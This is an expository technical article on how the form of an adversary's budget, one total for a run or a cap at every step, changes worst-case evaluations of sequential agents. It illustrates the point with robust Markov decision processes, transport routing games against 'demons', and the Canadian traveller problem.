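# Worst-case testing of sequential agents: one attack budget for the whole run or a fresh attack at every step

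## What an adversary's budget is and why its form matters

Worst-case testing judges a system by how it performs when an imagined opponent, the adversary, interferes with it to make the result as bad as possible. The adversary's budget is the amount of interference the test's rules allow. For a bridge, the budget may be a single number, such as the heaviest load. For a system that acts in many steps, like a delivery robot or a program that orders stock every morning, the tester must also decide whether the adversary gets one budget for the whole run, to use whenever it likes, or a fresh one at every step.

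Researchers in operations research, economics, control engineering and machine learning have all faced this choice, often under different names. It affects which failures a test finds, how severe they look, and which of two systems appears safer.

### The agent, the run and the worst case

Here, an agent is anything that picks actions one after another. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action from what it has observed. A run is one pass from start to finish, and the horizon, $T$, is the number of steps in a run.

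The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move from one state to the next, a probability for each starting state, and probabilities for the next state. "Markov" means that the next-state probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the run, often with later rewards discounted.

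The table of probabilities is normally an estimate. The nominal model is the model in which the estimate is right and nothing interferes. Worst-case analysis replaces it with a set $U$ of disturbances that the adversary may choose from, and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{b \in U}\ R(\pi, b),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $b$ the disturbance and $R$ the return. The inner part is the worst-case value of one policy: what it earns when the adversary makes the most harmful choice in $U$. The outer part picks the policy whose worst-case value is best. This is the minimax rule, and Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give the same formula as the definition of a robust Markov decision process. If the results are costs, the agent minimizes and the adversary maximizes, but nothing else changes.

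A policy therefore has a worst-case value only with respect to a specified set $U$. Most of the disagreement in this subject is about how to specify $U$.

### One total, or a cap on every step

Let $b_t \geq 0$ be the size of the disturbance at step $t$. It might be the number of roads that the adversary blocks, or how far it shifts a sensor reading. A global budget limits the sum:

$$G(B) = \{(b_1,\dots,b_T) : b_1 + \dots + b_T \leq B\}.$$

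A per-step budget limits each term and says nothing about the sum:

$$P(c) = \{(b_1,\dots,b_T) : b_t \leq c \text{ for every } t\}.$$

Under a global budget, the adversary's remaining budget is $B$ minus the disturbances so far. *Two-Stage Robust Optimization Problems with Two-Stage Uncertainty* (2021) gives about the smallest example, in which an adversary raises prices in two stages and can use in the second only what it left unused in the first. Under a per-step budget, nothing carries over from one step to the next.

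Both forms are common. In *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that see through a camera, the attacker may alter every frame from the start of the attack to the horizon, changing each pixel by at most a fixed $\varepsilon$. The adversary in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) alters the agent's actions rather than its observations, also with a fixed bound at each step. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) instead puts one limit on the whole sequence of false observations, which the adversary can divide among the steps as it chooses.

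The global form comes from problems that don't involve time. Bertsimas and Sim introduced "budgeted" uncertainty in 2003 and 2004 for optimization with uncertain costs. The older approach, box uncertainty, gave each cost its own interval and let all the costs take their worst values at once. The budgeted set was meant to be less pessimistic, as *Robust Permutation Flowshops Under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2026) recounts. It is less clear how large the budget should be. According to *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026), after more than twenty years of work it is still largely unknown how to derive such a set from data in a principled way.

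In Markov decision processes, the counterpart of the box is rectangular uncertainty, which lets the adversary choose the worst case in each state independently, so what it does in one state doesn't limit what it can do in the next. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) object that everything rarely goes wrong at once, and they cap the number of deviations from the nominal model instead. Their argument assumes that failures are independent. If each of four steps independently goes wrong one time in ten, then three or more go wrong in about 37 runs out of 10,000, and a tester may reasonably decline to plan for that. If one flood closes all the roads together, the argument fails and the box starts to look realistic.

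### Two routes

A small example shows the effect of this choice. A traveller has two routes and wants the one with the lower worst-case cost. Route A is a single step that costs 10, plus 12 if the adversary hits it. Route B has four steps that cost 2 each, plus 5 for every step the adversary hits. The adversary can hit each step at most once.

| Hits allowed | Worst cost, Route A | Worst cost, Route B | Minimax choice |
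|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal model) | 10 | 8 | B |
| One in total | 22 | 13 | B |
| Two in total | 22 | 18 | B |
| Three in total | 22 | 23 | A |
| One at every step | 22 | 28 | A |

The roads, prices and damage per hit are the same in every row, so the change in budget alone reverses the ranking. Using correct arithmetic, a tester who allows one or two hits per trip reports that Route B is safer, and one who allows a hit at every step reports the opposite.

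The reversal occurs because the routes differ in length. A per-step budget gives the adversary a larger total budget the longer the run lasts, which penalizes any plan that takes many small steps. Here, the adversary gets one hit on Route A and four on Route B. A global budget of one or two hits doesn't grow with the number of steps, and Route B then benefits from spreading its risk, since a single hit spoils only a quarter of the trip.

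The last two rows also lead to the same decision, although their worst cases differ. The traveller takes Route A for any budget of three hits or more. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) proves more generally that some problems have a threshold past which a larger budget no longer changes the optimal solution. So the form of the budget can leave a decision unchanged but still make a large difference to the number that a tester publishes.

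### When one adversary is stronger than the other

Whether per-step budgets are harsher than whole-run budgets depends on what the comparison holds fixed, so the table does not prove that they are.

Suppose first that both adversaries have the same cap $c$ on each step, so the global one must satisfy both $b_t \leq c$ and $b_1 + \dots + b_T \leq B$. The per-step adversary can then copy anything the global one does, because $P(c)$ requires only that $b_t \leq c$ at each step. If $B < cT$, it can also do more, because the sequence $(c, c, \dots, c)$ exceeds the global limit. This is the case in the route example, where both adversaries may hit a step at most once.

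If we instead remove the global adversary's cap on single steps and set $c = B/T$, the totals match, since a per-step adversary who uses its full allowance at every step spends exactly $B$ over the run. Any sequence in $P(B/T)$ adds up to at most $T \times B/T = B$, so it lies in $G(B)$, and the global adversary can now copy any attack the per-step adversary can make. With two or more steps, it can also play $(B, 0, \dots, 0)$, which the per-step adversary cannot play because it puts $T$ times the permitted amount on one step.

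In both cases, a larger set never hurts the adversary, which can ignore the extra options, so every policy's worst-case value is equal or worse under the larger set. The same is true of an adversary that reacts to events, because every sequence its reactions produce must still lie in the set. The inclusions do not determine how policies rank, because a larger set can worsen their values by different amounts. The table shows how easily this can change the order of two routes.

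Between the two matchings, where $B/T < c < B$, neither adversary can do everything the other can. The global adversary can put more than $c$ into a single step, while the per-step adversary can use $c$ at every step, for a total greater than $B$. Either may do more harm, depending on the task. Calling one model harsher than the other is therefore meaningless without specifying which quantity the comparison matches.

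Concentrating the budget helps the adversary only in some cases, such as when small hits do nothing or when some steps matter more than others. Suppose the adversary has a total of one hit to use on Route B. If damage is proportional to size, four quarter-hits add 5 to the traveller's total, the same as one whole hit. But if a road can only be open or blocked, a quarter-hit does nothing, so the total stays at 8 under the per-step adversary with $c = 1/4$, compared with 13 under the global budget. Now suppose a whole hit adds 14 on one bridge and 2 on each of the other three steps. With proportional damage, spreading the attack evenly still adds 5, while concentrating it on the bridge adds 14. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the video game Pong, where a wrong move matters much less when the ball is far away than when it is reaching the paddle.

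An adversary that can concentrate its budget must also decide when to use it, a problem a per-step adversary never has. *ACReL* (2021) trains an adversary with one budget per run to change the probabilities of an agent's moves near a patch of lava. In one run, it uses the whole budget at the start and pushes the agent in. In another, it does the same but fails, and can't interfere for the rest of the run. In a third, it uses much of the budget early but keeps a reserve. At one point it even nudges the agent toward its goal, then it uses the rest on a last move that puts the agent right beside the lava.

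How to match totals depends on how the total is measured, too, and this is easy to get wrong. Kumar and colleagues do not add up the sizes. They add the squares and take the square root:

$$\sqrt{b_1^2 + b_2^2 + \dots + b_T^2} \leq B.$$

A steady disturbance of size $c$ then has a total of $c\sqrt{T}$, so the matched cap is $B/\sqrt{T}$. Over 100 steps, that is a tenth of $B$, compared with a hundredth under the plain sum. Discounting changes the conversion again. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) measures a disturbance by how far the true transition probabilities differ from the model's, and gives each step $\gamma$ times the weight of the one before. A cap of $\bar\delta$ on each step then implies a total of at most $\bar\delta/(1-\gamma)$, even if the run never ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit is a hundred times the cap.

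Many models use both limits, which is often sensible because a global budget alone would let an attacker replace a whole camera image in one frame. The attack on self-driving policies in *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) caps the size of each disturbance and limits the number of steps the attacker may disturb to $\Gamma$. *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026) likewise defines the classical budgeted set by a limit on the sum and a limit on each item. In work on attacks against a learner's training data, *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a limit on how much data the attacker may touch a volume constraint, and a limit on how far it may change any item a magnitude constraint.

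A budget can also take a form between these two. *Partially Adaptive Robust Optimization for Uncertain Fluid Processing Networks* (2026) divides time into intervals and limits the disturbance that accumulates within each one. This is a per-step budget if each interval is one step long, and a global budget if one interval covers the whole run. A tester who finds both extremes unrealistic can choose a length in between, such as a week.

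### What each side knows, and how often the tester tries

Two tests can share a budget, in form and in size, and still differ in ways that people often put down to the budget.

One difference between adversaries is whether they have to plan ahead. A committed adversary fixes all its disturbances before the run starts, while an adaptive adversary chooses each one after seeing the run so far. Mannor and colleagues illustrate the gap with an action that leads by chance from a state $s_0$ to either $s_1$ or $s_2$, when only one state may deviate from the nominal model. The committed adversary has to choose that state beforehand, but the adaptive one can wait to see where the agent lands and make that state deviate. If, for example, the odds are even and landing in the deviating state causes a loss of 10, the committed adversary causes an average loss of 5 and the adaptive one causes a loss of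 10 every time.

Under rectangular uncertainty that gap disappears, because a committed adversary can spoil both states. Grand-Clément proves a general version for agents whose action depends only on the current state. If the adversary may choose independently for every state and action, one that sees the whole history and changes its choice over time does no better than one that fixes the transition probabilities once. So adaptivity matters most when the adversary has a budget it can save for later steps.

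Even with a fresh budget at each step, it matters who moves first within the step. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent has two actions, one leading to a good state and the other to a bad one, and the adversary decides which is which. If the adversary decides before the agent acts, the agent can toss a coin and reach the good state half the time, but if it decides afterwards, the agent never reaches it. Ou and Bi describe the first case as a nature that must commit and the second as a nature that can react, and note that the first generally leads to less conservative policies.

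The agent's best choice can also depend on whether it sees how much of the budget the adversary has spent. Suppose the adversary is allowed three hits for the whole trip in the two-route example, and the trip now starts with a stretch of road where a hit does no harm but still counts. A traveller who notices one hit there knows that at most two remain, so she takes Route B, where the worst case is now at most 18. If she can't notice hits, she must allow for three and take Route A. An agent that can count hits should therefore treat the remaining budget as part of the state it acts on.

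In Mannor and colleagues' adaptive model, the agent sees each deviation after it happens, while their committed model hides deviations from the agent. They defend the first assumption with the example of a helicopter pilot choosing a route, who would almost certainly notice a storm. Grand-Clément is more cautious, because an agent normally sees only which state came next, and an unlucky outcome under the nominal model can look exactly like a deliberate deviation. The agent can be sure of a deviation only if what happened was impossible under the nominal model.

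A worst-case value assumes an adversary that finds the most harmful choice in the set, but real testers have to search for it. The number of attempts they may make across repeated runs is the search budget. Suppose a run has 100 steps, the adversary can attack only once, and only an attack on one particular step does any damage. A tester who picks the step at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the failure. With 100 independent tries, the chance of finding it at least once is about 63 percent. The extra tries improve the tester's knowledge of the policy's worst-case value but don't change the value itself. A short search that finds no failure is therefore weak evidence of safety, whatever the attack budget within each run.

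Studies of image classifiers routinely separate the limit on a disturbance from the effort spent searching for it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) sets a disturbance budget of 0.1, the most that an attack may alter an image. The search runs for 20 rounds, adjusting the disturbance to increase the classifier's error, with several random restarts. *CIVA* makes the same separation for agents, with one limit on each frame's disturbance and another, small limit on computing time per frame.

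With agents, it is easier to confuse the number of attempts with the number of steps attacked in a run, because a hundred of either sounds like a hundred attacks. But damage does not carry over from one run to another. If a tester with a one-hit budget tries Route B a thousand times, the worst trip still costs 13.

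## Choosing a route against one demon or a demon at every junction

The traveller in the two-route example chose one route and kept to it. Transport researchers usually let her decide which way to go by a random draw, and the adversary, which they call a demon, must pick its target without seeing the draw. In some of their models, a single demon has one attack for the whole road network, which is a global budget. In others, each junction has its own demon with its own attack, which amounts to a per-step budget with each junction as a step.

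### One attack on the whole network

Engineers often don't know how frequently each road in a network is slow or closed, but methods for judging the network's reliability used to assume that they did. Bell (2000), in *A game theory approach to measuring the performance reliability of transport networks*, replaced the missing frequencies with a game in which a traveller looks for the path with the lowest expected cost and an "evil entity" picks the road conditions that make this cost as high as possible. Bell offered the outcome as a cautious measure of a network's performance, for users who are extremely pessimistic about it. Bell (2007), in *Mixed Routing Strategies for Hazardous Materials*, applied the same idea to dangerous cargo.

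The game needs four quantities for each link, or stretch of road. The traveller uses link $i$ with probability $p_i$ and pays $c_i$ for it. The demon attacks it with probability $q_i$, and an attack adds a loss of $L_i$ if the traveller is there. Schmöcker and Fonzone (2015), in *Decision Principles for Routing Strategies*, write the problem as

$$\min_{p}\ \max_{q}\ \Big(\sum_i p_i c_i + \sum_i p_i q_i L_i\Big), \qquad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

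The probabilities $p_i$ must describe possible journeys, so the chance of reaching a junction equals the chance of leaving it. The condition on $q$ sets the demon's budget at exactly one attack somewhere in the network. Bell chose one because a major incident is so unlikely that the traveller need not plan for two.

Suppose the traveller has settled on her probabilities. The second sum is then a weighted average of the numbers $p_i L_i$, with the demon's probabilities as weights. An average can't exceed its largest term, and the demon reaches that term by putting its whole attack on the link where $p_i L_i$ is largest. So the worst case for a given $p$ is

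$$\sum_i p_i c_i + \max_i\, p_i L_i.$$

Transport researchers call $p_i L_i$ the exposure on link $i$. The traveller wants the plan that minimizes the expected route cost plus the largest exposure on any link. This problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even for big networks.

Mixing routes lowers the exposure. Suppose two roads each cost 10, and an attack adds 20 on the first and 30 on the second. Always taking the first road has a worst-case cost of 30, and always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 40. If a traveller takes the first road on 60 percent of her trips and the second on 40 percent, her exposure (the chance she is on a road times the cost an attack adds there) is 12 on each, so her expected cost is 22 wherever the demon strikes. The demon still attacks on every trip, but often on the road she didn't take. Bell (2006) showed in *Mixed Route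 Strategies for the Risk-Averse Shipment of Hazardous Materials* that a mix of routes is in general the safest strategy for repeated shipments with unknown incident probabilities.

As with Grand-Clément's coin toss, the gain disappears if the adversary moves second, because every trip would then cost at least 30. The gain also depends on judging the plan by its average cost. On a single trip, the mix above can cost 40, which is more than the first road can ever cost. Schmöcker and Fonzone therefore say that a traveller who plays the game only once should apply the minimax rule, which they credit to the statistician Abraham Wald, and take a single route.

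### A fresh attack at every junction

Schmöcker, Bell and colleagues (2009), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Determination of Hyperpaths in Transportation Networks*, put a demon at every junction instead. Each demon may delay one of the roads leaving its junction, and its attack doesn't use up any other demon's. A hyperpath is the set of paths the traveller might take, given her probabilities at each turn. The derivation appears in the proceedings *Transportation and Traffic Theory 2009*, edited by Lam, Wong and Lo.

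It starts with one junction. Let $u_a$ be the cost of leaving by road $a$ and continuing to the destination, without any delay on road $a$ itself, and let $d_a$ be the most that the demon can add there. If the demon strikes road $b$, the traveller's expected cost is

$$\sum_a p_a u_a + p_b d_b.$$

The demon picks the road with the largest $p_b d_b$. For a given ceiling $w$ on these products, the traveller should fill the cheapest roads first, each up to the share $w/d_a$, and the best ceiling is one at which all the roads she uses are full. So on every road in use, $p_a d_a = w$. If we write $f_a = 1/d_a$, then $p_a = w f_a$, and because the shares must add up to one,

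$$w = \frac{1}{\sum_a f_a}, \qquad p_a = \frac{f_a}{\sum_a f_a}.$$

The share of each road is thus proportional to $1/d_a$. A road with half the possible delay gets twice the traffic. Putting these shares into the cost gives the value of the junction, the expected cost from there to the destination:

$$\lambda = \sum_a p_a u_a + w = \frac{1 + \sum_a f_a u_a}{\sum_a f_a}.$$

All sums run over the roads in use. The traveller goes through the roads in order of increasing $u_a$, adding the next one as long as its $u_a$ is below the value $\lambda$ she has reached so far. The possible delay on the new road doesn't affect this test, so a road with a fast onward journey and a very long worst-case delay still belongs in the plan, although it gets only a small share of the trips.

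Every road in use must give the traveller the same expected travel time, $u_a + q_a d_a = \lambda$, so the demon delays road $a$ with probability $q_a = f_a(\lambda - u_a)$. This probability is high where a delay would hurt the traveller and zero where the traveller would still have good enough alternatives.

When there is a demon at every junction, their budgets are separate, so the value of a junction depends only on the junctions further along and the traveller can work backwards from the destination. This method fails with a single demon because an attack on one road can't also fall on another, so the best plan at one junction depends on the exposure everywhere in the network. In the linear program, a single demon adds one ceiling $M$ to the route cost, with $p_a d_a \leq M$ on every link, while a demon at each junction adds a sum of ceilings $\sum_i w_i$, one for each junction $i$, with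 $p_a d_a \leq w_i$ on the links that leave it.

### The same formula at a bus stop

Schmöcker and colleagues could solve this second game with an algorithm that Spiess and Florian had published in 1989 for a problem with no adversary. In that problem, a passenger waits at a stop that several bus lines serve. She knows how often each line runs but not when the next bus is due, so she picks a set of acceptable lines and boards whichever comes first.

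If buses arrive at random and line $a$ comes $f_a$ times an hour on average, an acceptable bus comes $\sum_a f_a$ times an hour on average. Her average wait is $1/\sum_a f_a$, and line $a$ is the first to arrive with probability $f_a/\sum_a f_a$. Adding the wait to the average remaining journey gives $(1 + \sum_a f_a u_a)/\sum_a f_a$, which is exactly the value of a junction with a demon. A road on which the demon can add ten minutes corresponds to a bus line with an average interval of ten minutes.

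The two problems also agree across the whole network, because Spiess and Florian's linear program is the same as the one with a ceiling at each junction. But their passenger model needs strong assumptions about the buses, and its formula no longer fits if the lines run at regular intervals or if a screen at the stop shows when the next bus is due. The demon model needs only a maximum delay for each road. It is more pessimistic, because its $\lambda$ is the travel time under the worst attack, whereas in the passenger model $\lambda$ is an ordinary average.

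### Which demon spreads the traveller out more

Schmöcker and colleagues compared the two games on a small network. They report that the traveller can use more of the available links (a denser hyperpath) against a single demon than against a demon at every junction, although one might expect the opposite.

The two routes from the opening example, with one link on Route A and four on Route B, show how this can happen. The traveller has no further choice after the first link of Route B, so the demon at each later junction is certain to delay her. The last three links add $3 \times (2 + 5) = 21$, so $u_a$ for leaving by Route B is 23 before any delay on its first link. The total for Route A is at most 22, so the traveller never uses Route B.

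Against a single demon she uses both routes, taking Route A on 5 trips out of 17 and Route B on the other 12. This makes the exposure equal on all five links, at about 3.5, and her expected cost is about 12.1. When every junction has a demon, the penalty on long plans that earlier reversed the minimax choice therefore removes one route altogether. Schmöcker and colleagues say only that this "can" happen, though, and the result may well go the other way when all paths have the same number of links.

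### Twelve links and six paths

Schmöcker and Fonzone use a network in which all paths have the same length. Nine junctions form a 3 by 3 grid, and the traveller goes from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. Links 1 and 2 run along the top row, 6 and 7 along the middle row, and 11 and 12 along the bottom. Links 3, 4 and 5 go down from the top row to the middle, and 8, 9 and 10 from the middle row to the bottom.

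| Link | Cost | Loss | Link | Cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 25 | 7 | 10 | 35 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 8 | 9 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 9 | 6 | 25 |
| 4 | 8 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 25 |
| 6 | 3 | 50 | 12 | 10 | 25 |

Six paths lead to the destination. For a traveller who always takes the same one, the costs follow by addition:

| Path | Links | No attack | Worst single attack | All links hit |
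|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 27 | 62 | 122 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 34 | 69 | 154 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 9, 12 | 35 | 60 | 135 |
| 4 | 3, 6, 7, 10 | 21 | 71 | 181 |
| 5 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 22 | 72 | 162 |
| 6 | 3, 8, 11, 12 | 24 | 64 | 139 |

Path 4 is best without attacks, Path 3 with one attack, and Path 1 with an attack at every junction. Path 3 is the slowest of the six without attacks, but none of its links has a loss above 25. Path 1 has a link with a loss of 35, but it has the lowest total loss.

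Schmöcker and Fonzone then let the traveller mix paths. They report a cost of 21.26 when she fears no attack, 43.60 with one attack in total, and 123.92 when the demon can hit all 12 links. The first and last figures should be 21 and 122, the costs of always taking Path 4 and Path 1. They are slightly too high because the solution method builds the plan over many rounds. In each round, the demon strikes the most exposed links, and the program finds the best path against that strike and adds it to the plan with a weight that shrinks as the rounds go on. A few percent of the trips therefore stay on paths that were best only in early rounds.

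The middle figure has a larger error. Their plan for one attack uses three paths, with about 53 percent of trips on Path 1, 37 percent on Path 5 and 9 percent on Path 6. A direct solution of the linear program from the same link data gives a better plan with four:

| Path | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trips | 44.0% | 17.6% | 30.8% | 7.7% |

The expected route cost is 26.64 and the largest exposure is 15.38, for a total of 42.02. The demon can guarantee the same total by attacking link 1 with probability 28.1 percent, link 3 with 45.1 percent, link 6 with 4.0 percent and link 10 with 22.9 percent, because every path then has an expected cost of at least 42.02. This solution and the grid calculations that follow are not in the published work, and anyone building on them should recheck them.

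Against a single demon, choosing a path at random lowers the traveller's expected total for the trip from 60, the total for the best fixed path, to 42. Randomizing doesn't help when the demon can attack every link at once, because being unpredictable then makes no path safer.

### A demon at every junction of the grid

Schmöcker and Fonzone did not solve this network for a demon at every junction, but the formula for $\lambda$ makes it easy to do by hand. The junction above the destination has only one exit, link 10, so its value is $5 + 35 = 40$. The junction to the left of the destination has only link 12, so its value is $10 + 25 = 35$.

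From the centre of the grid, link 7 has an onward cost of $10 + 40 = 50$ and a possible delay of 35, and link 9 has an onward cost of $6 + 35 = 41$ and a possible delay of 25. The value of the centre is therefore

$$\lambda = \frac{1 + 50/35 + 41/25}{1/35 + 1/25} \approx 59.3,$$

and the traveller takes link 7 on about 42 percent of her visits and link 9 on the other 58. Continuing backwards gives the value of every junction, laid out here as on the map:

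| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 103.1 (origin) | 76.7 | 59.0 |
| Middle | 84.8 | 59.3 | 40.0 |
| Bottom | 62.0 | 35.0 | 0 (destination) |

The worst-case value at the origin is about 103.1, of which about 27.9 is route cost and 75.2 is delay. Trips use all six paths, with shares ranging from 31 percent on Path 1 to 5 percent on Path 4. On this grid, trips use more paths with a demon at every junction than with a single demon, where they use four, or three in the published solution.

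The value is below 122 because a demon still has to guess wherever the traveller has a choice. If her path were fixed, the four demons along it would hit every link she took. Mixing routes saves her about 19, nearly the same as against the single demon, but from a much higher starting point. Four of the eight junctions before the destination have only one exit, so the demons there can't miss.

We can also ask what happens to a traveller who prepares for the wrong opponent.

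| Traveller's plan | Cost against one demon | Cost against a demon at every junction |
|---|---|---|
| Best mix against one demon | 42.0 | 116.2 |
| Best mix against a demon at every junction | 45.0 | 103.1 |
| Always Path 3 | 60 | 135 |
| Always Path 1 | 62 | 122 |

The first two plans swap order between the columns, and so do the last two. Preparing for demons everywhere when there is only one adds 3 to the traveller's total, or about 7 percent. Preparing for one when they are everywhere adds 13, or about 13 percent. In this network, the plan for the per-step budget protects her for a fairly small increase, but that isn't guaranteed in other networks. In the two-route example, that plan means always taking Route A, which gives a total of 22 against a single demon instead of 12.1.

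Eight demons do more harm than one, so to compare the two forms fairly, we can shrink the loss that each of the eight can cause. The result depends on which total we match to the single demon's. If each causes an eighth of the full loss, the attacks add up to one full attack over the whole network, and the traveller's cost falls to about 35.9. The single demon can do at least this much harm, because it could copy the eight by striking one junction chosen at random, and the cost under it is 42.0. But a trip passes only four junctions, so we could instead let each of the eight cause a quarter of the full loss. The attacks then add up to one full attack along any trip, and the cost is about 46.4, higher than under the single demon.

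The earlier argument that a global budget does at least as much harm as a per-step one when the totals match seems to fail here, because a single demon can waste its budget. It has to choose a link before the trip, and often strikes one the traveller never reaches. The weakened demons stand at every junction, so every trip meets four of them. A tester who gives an attacker "one disturbance per run" should therefore say whether a disturbance that misses the agent counts towards that limit.

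### Several demons, and a choosy one

Szeto and colleagues (2007) studied a case between one demon and a demon at every junction, with several demons that act independently and can each disable one link anywhere in the network. According to Schmöcker and colleagues, Szeto's group showed that this game can have more than one solution, so it may not give a single list of critical roads. Because the demons don't coordinate, two of them can attack the same link by accident, which a single demon with several attacks would never do.

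Schmöcker and Fonzone extend Bell's game in a different direction. The demon may make up to $n$ attacks, and each link also carries a background risk $z_i$ that has nothing to do with how often the traveller uses it, such as ice on a bridge. The cost becomes

$$\sum_i p_i c_i + \sum_i p_i L_i\,(z_i + q_i - z_i q_i), \qquad \sum_i q_i \leq n, \qquad q_i \leq f(p_i).$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that an accident, the demon or both strike the link. The function $f$ limits how likely an attack on a link can be, given how often the traveller uses it. (It is unrelated to the $f_a$ of the bus lines.) With one attack, no background risk and no limit from $f$, the model reduces to Bell's game. If the demon has no power, only the background risk remains.

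The choosy demon falls between these two cases. It can strike all 12 links of the grid, but it strikes only those that the traveller uses on at least half of her trips. Schmöcker and Fonzone report a cost of 86.08, compared with 123.92 for a demon that strikes everywhere. Their traveller divides her trips so that no link carries more than half of them, and the demon attacks only five links.

The traveller could do much better than 86.08. She must leave by link 1 or link 3 and arrive by link 10 or link 12, so at least one link in each pair carries half the trips or more. She can keep it to one in each pair by putting 49 percent of her trips on Path 1, 2 percent on Path 3, 25 percent on Path 5 and 24 percent on Path 6. Only links 1 and 12 then reach the threshold, at 51 percent each, and her cost is about 50.7. The solution method apparently settled on 86.08 because each round computes the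 best path against the last attack, without accounting for how a small change in the plan would prevent that attack. It is still true that a demon that reacts to heavy use is much less dangerous than one that strikes regardless, even when both have the same budget.

### Whether anyone really faces a demon

The obvious objection is that no demon controls real roads. Snow doesn't block a road because the traveller prefers it. Schmöcker and Fonzone largely accept this. They call pure games against demons "rare for practical applications" and suspect that the lack of realism is one reason hardly anyone uses this kind of routing in practice.

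They retell an old dispute about the same point. In 1960 the anthropologist Davenport reported that fishermen in a Jamaican village, who could not predict the sea currents, divided their fishing between places in nearly the proportions that game theory recommends against an intelligent opponent. Kozelka, and later Read and Read, answered that the sea doesn't respond to what fishermen do, so the fishermen could learn how often each current comes and always fish where the average catch is best. Bagnato replied in 1974 that the currents might depart from their past frequencies for a while, and a family that has to eat every week can't wait for the average to return. A mixed strategy guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the currents do.

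Schmöcker and Fonzone argue that the choice between one route and a mix depends on whether the traveller's own choices affect the risk. If they don't, and if each decision stands alone, she should pick a single route even if she is extremely pessimistic. If they do, mixing routes makes sense, and the opponent need not be a person. Thieves and terrorists can learn a route, so firms that carry money often change theirs. Residents can also get angry about nuclear waste that always comes down the same street, and equipment can wear out from heavy use. In such cases, the chance of trouble rises faster than the use of the road, and the function $f$ describes how fast.

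This reply is reasonable, but Bell's game was attractive because it needed no data on how likely incidents are. The extended model needs the losses, the background risks and the shape of $f$, and Schmöcker and Fonzone acknowledge that someone would have to estimate these, partly from incident records and partly by asking travellers what they fear. They also found that Bell's simpler plan stays close to the extended model's plan for a wide range of shapes of $f$, as long as the demon is determined to strike and can do so only once. With more attacks, the two plans can differ a lot.

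The number of attacks is open to the same doubt. Schmöcker and Fonzone challenge Bell's limit of one incident by citing coordinated terrorist attacks, earthquakes, and snowfall that closed all the roads in parts of Sweden. A traveller may also have reason to expect no incident, in which case she should use the short route more often than she would under Bell's plan.

### Why a navigation system might plan junction by junction

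A firm that sends the same cargo every week can follow a mix of routes over the year, but a driver with a navigation system makes the trip once and wants to know when she will arrive. In *Time-dependent Hyperstar algorithm for robust vehicle navigation in time-dependent stochastic road networks*, Bell, Trozzi and colleagues conjecture that the junction-by-junction view is the more natural way to handle uncertainty in route guidance, although they call it myopic because it limits exposure to delay at each junction separately, not over the whole trip. A driver thinks about a possible delay on the way to the next junction and weighs up the alternatives.

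Unlike the earlier method, theirs works forward from the origin and divides the traveller's probabilities among the roads entering a junction rather than those leaving it. It therefore gives her a pessimistic arrival time for each junction, whereas the backward version would give the time by which she needs to set off. Because she makes the trip only once, the probabilities no longer represent how often to take each road, and Bell and colleagues interpret them as a measure of how attractive each road is.

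The test used a grid of 64 junctions with random road lengths, where traffic moves at 50 kilometres an hour for the first six minutes and at 20 after that. With almost no possible delay, the trip takes 0.39 hours. With random maximum delays of up to six minutes per road, the pessimistic estimate is 0.75 hours, nearly double, partly because the early delays push more of the trip into the slow period. Only one attractive road leads to the first junction after the start, so the method adds that road's full maximum delay of about five minutes. At that junction, the driver can take a road with a maximum delay of under five minutes or one with a maximum of about 20 seconds, and the method favours the second.

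Bell and colleagues acknowledge that such an estimate is too pessimistic for most trips, because maximum delays rarely occur. They address this by rerunning the search at every junction, starting from the driver's actual arrival time, so a fast first kilometre immediately improves the forecast. The new search still allows for a demon at each junction ahead, however bad the trip has been so far. Under a global budget of one attack, a driver who had already sat through the delay could take the shortest route home, if she knew the delay was the attack. Planning for roads that she finds blocked during the trip therefore requires a model that counts the attacks already used.

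## Travelling when roads fail on the way

In *Shortest paths without a map*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1991) considered a traveller whose map marks some roads as possibly closed by snow. She finds out whether a marked road is open only when she reaches one end of it. They called her task the Canadian traveller's problem and described it as a game against a "malicious adversary" who sets the weather.

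Bar-Noy and Schieber studied a version in which at most $k$ roads are closed in *The Canadian Traveller Problem* (1991). This is a global budget, so the traveller can count the closures she finds and replan based on how many could remain. Demaine, Huang and colleagues state two other usual assumptions in *Canadians Should Travel Randomly*: a closed road stays closed for the whole trip, and at least one route to the destination stays open.

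### Comparing her with a traveller who knew

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis did not judge the traveller by the length of her trip alone. They divided it by the length of the trip she would have made if she had known about the closures from the start:

$$\text{competitive ratio} = \frac{\text{distance she travels}}{\text{length of the shortest open route}}.$$

The adversary picks the closures that make this ratio as large as possible. Bar-Noy and Schieber looked instead for the strategy with the shortest worst-case travel time, and the best strategy can differ between the two criteria even when the budget is the same.

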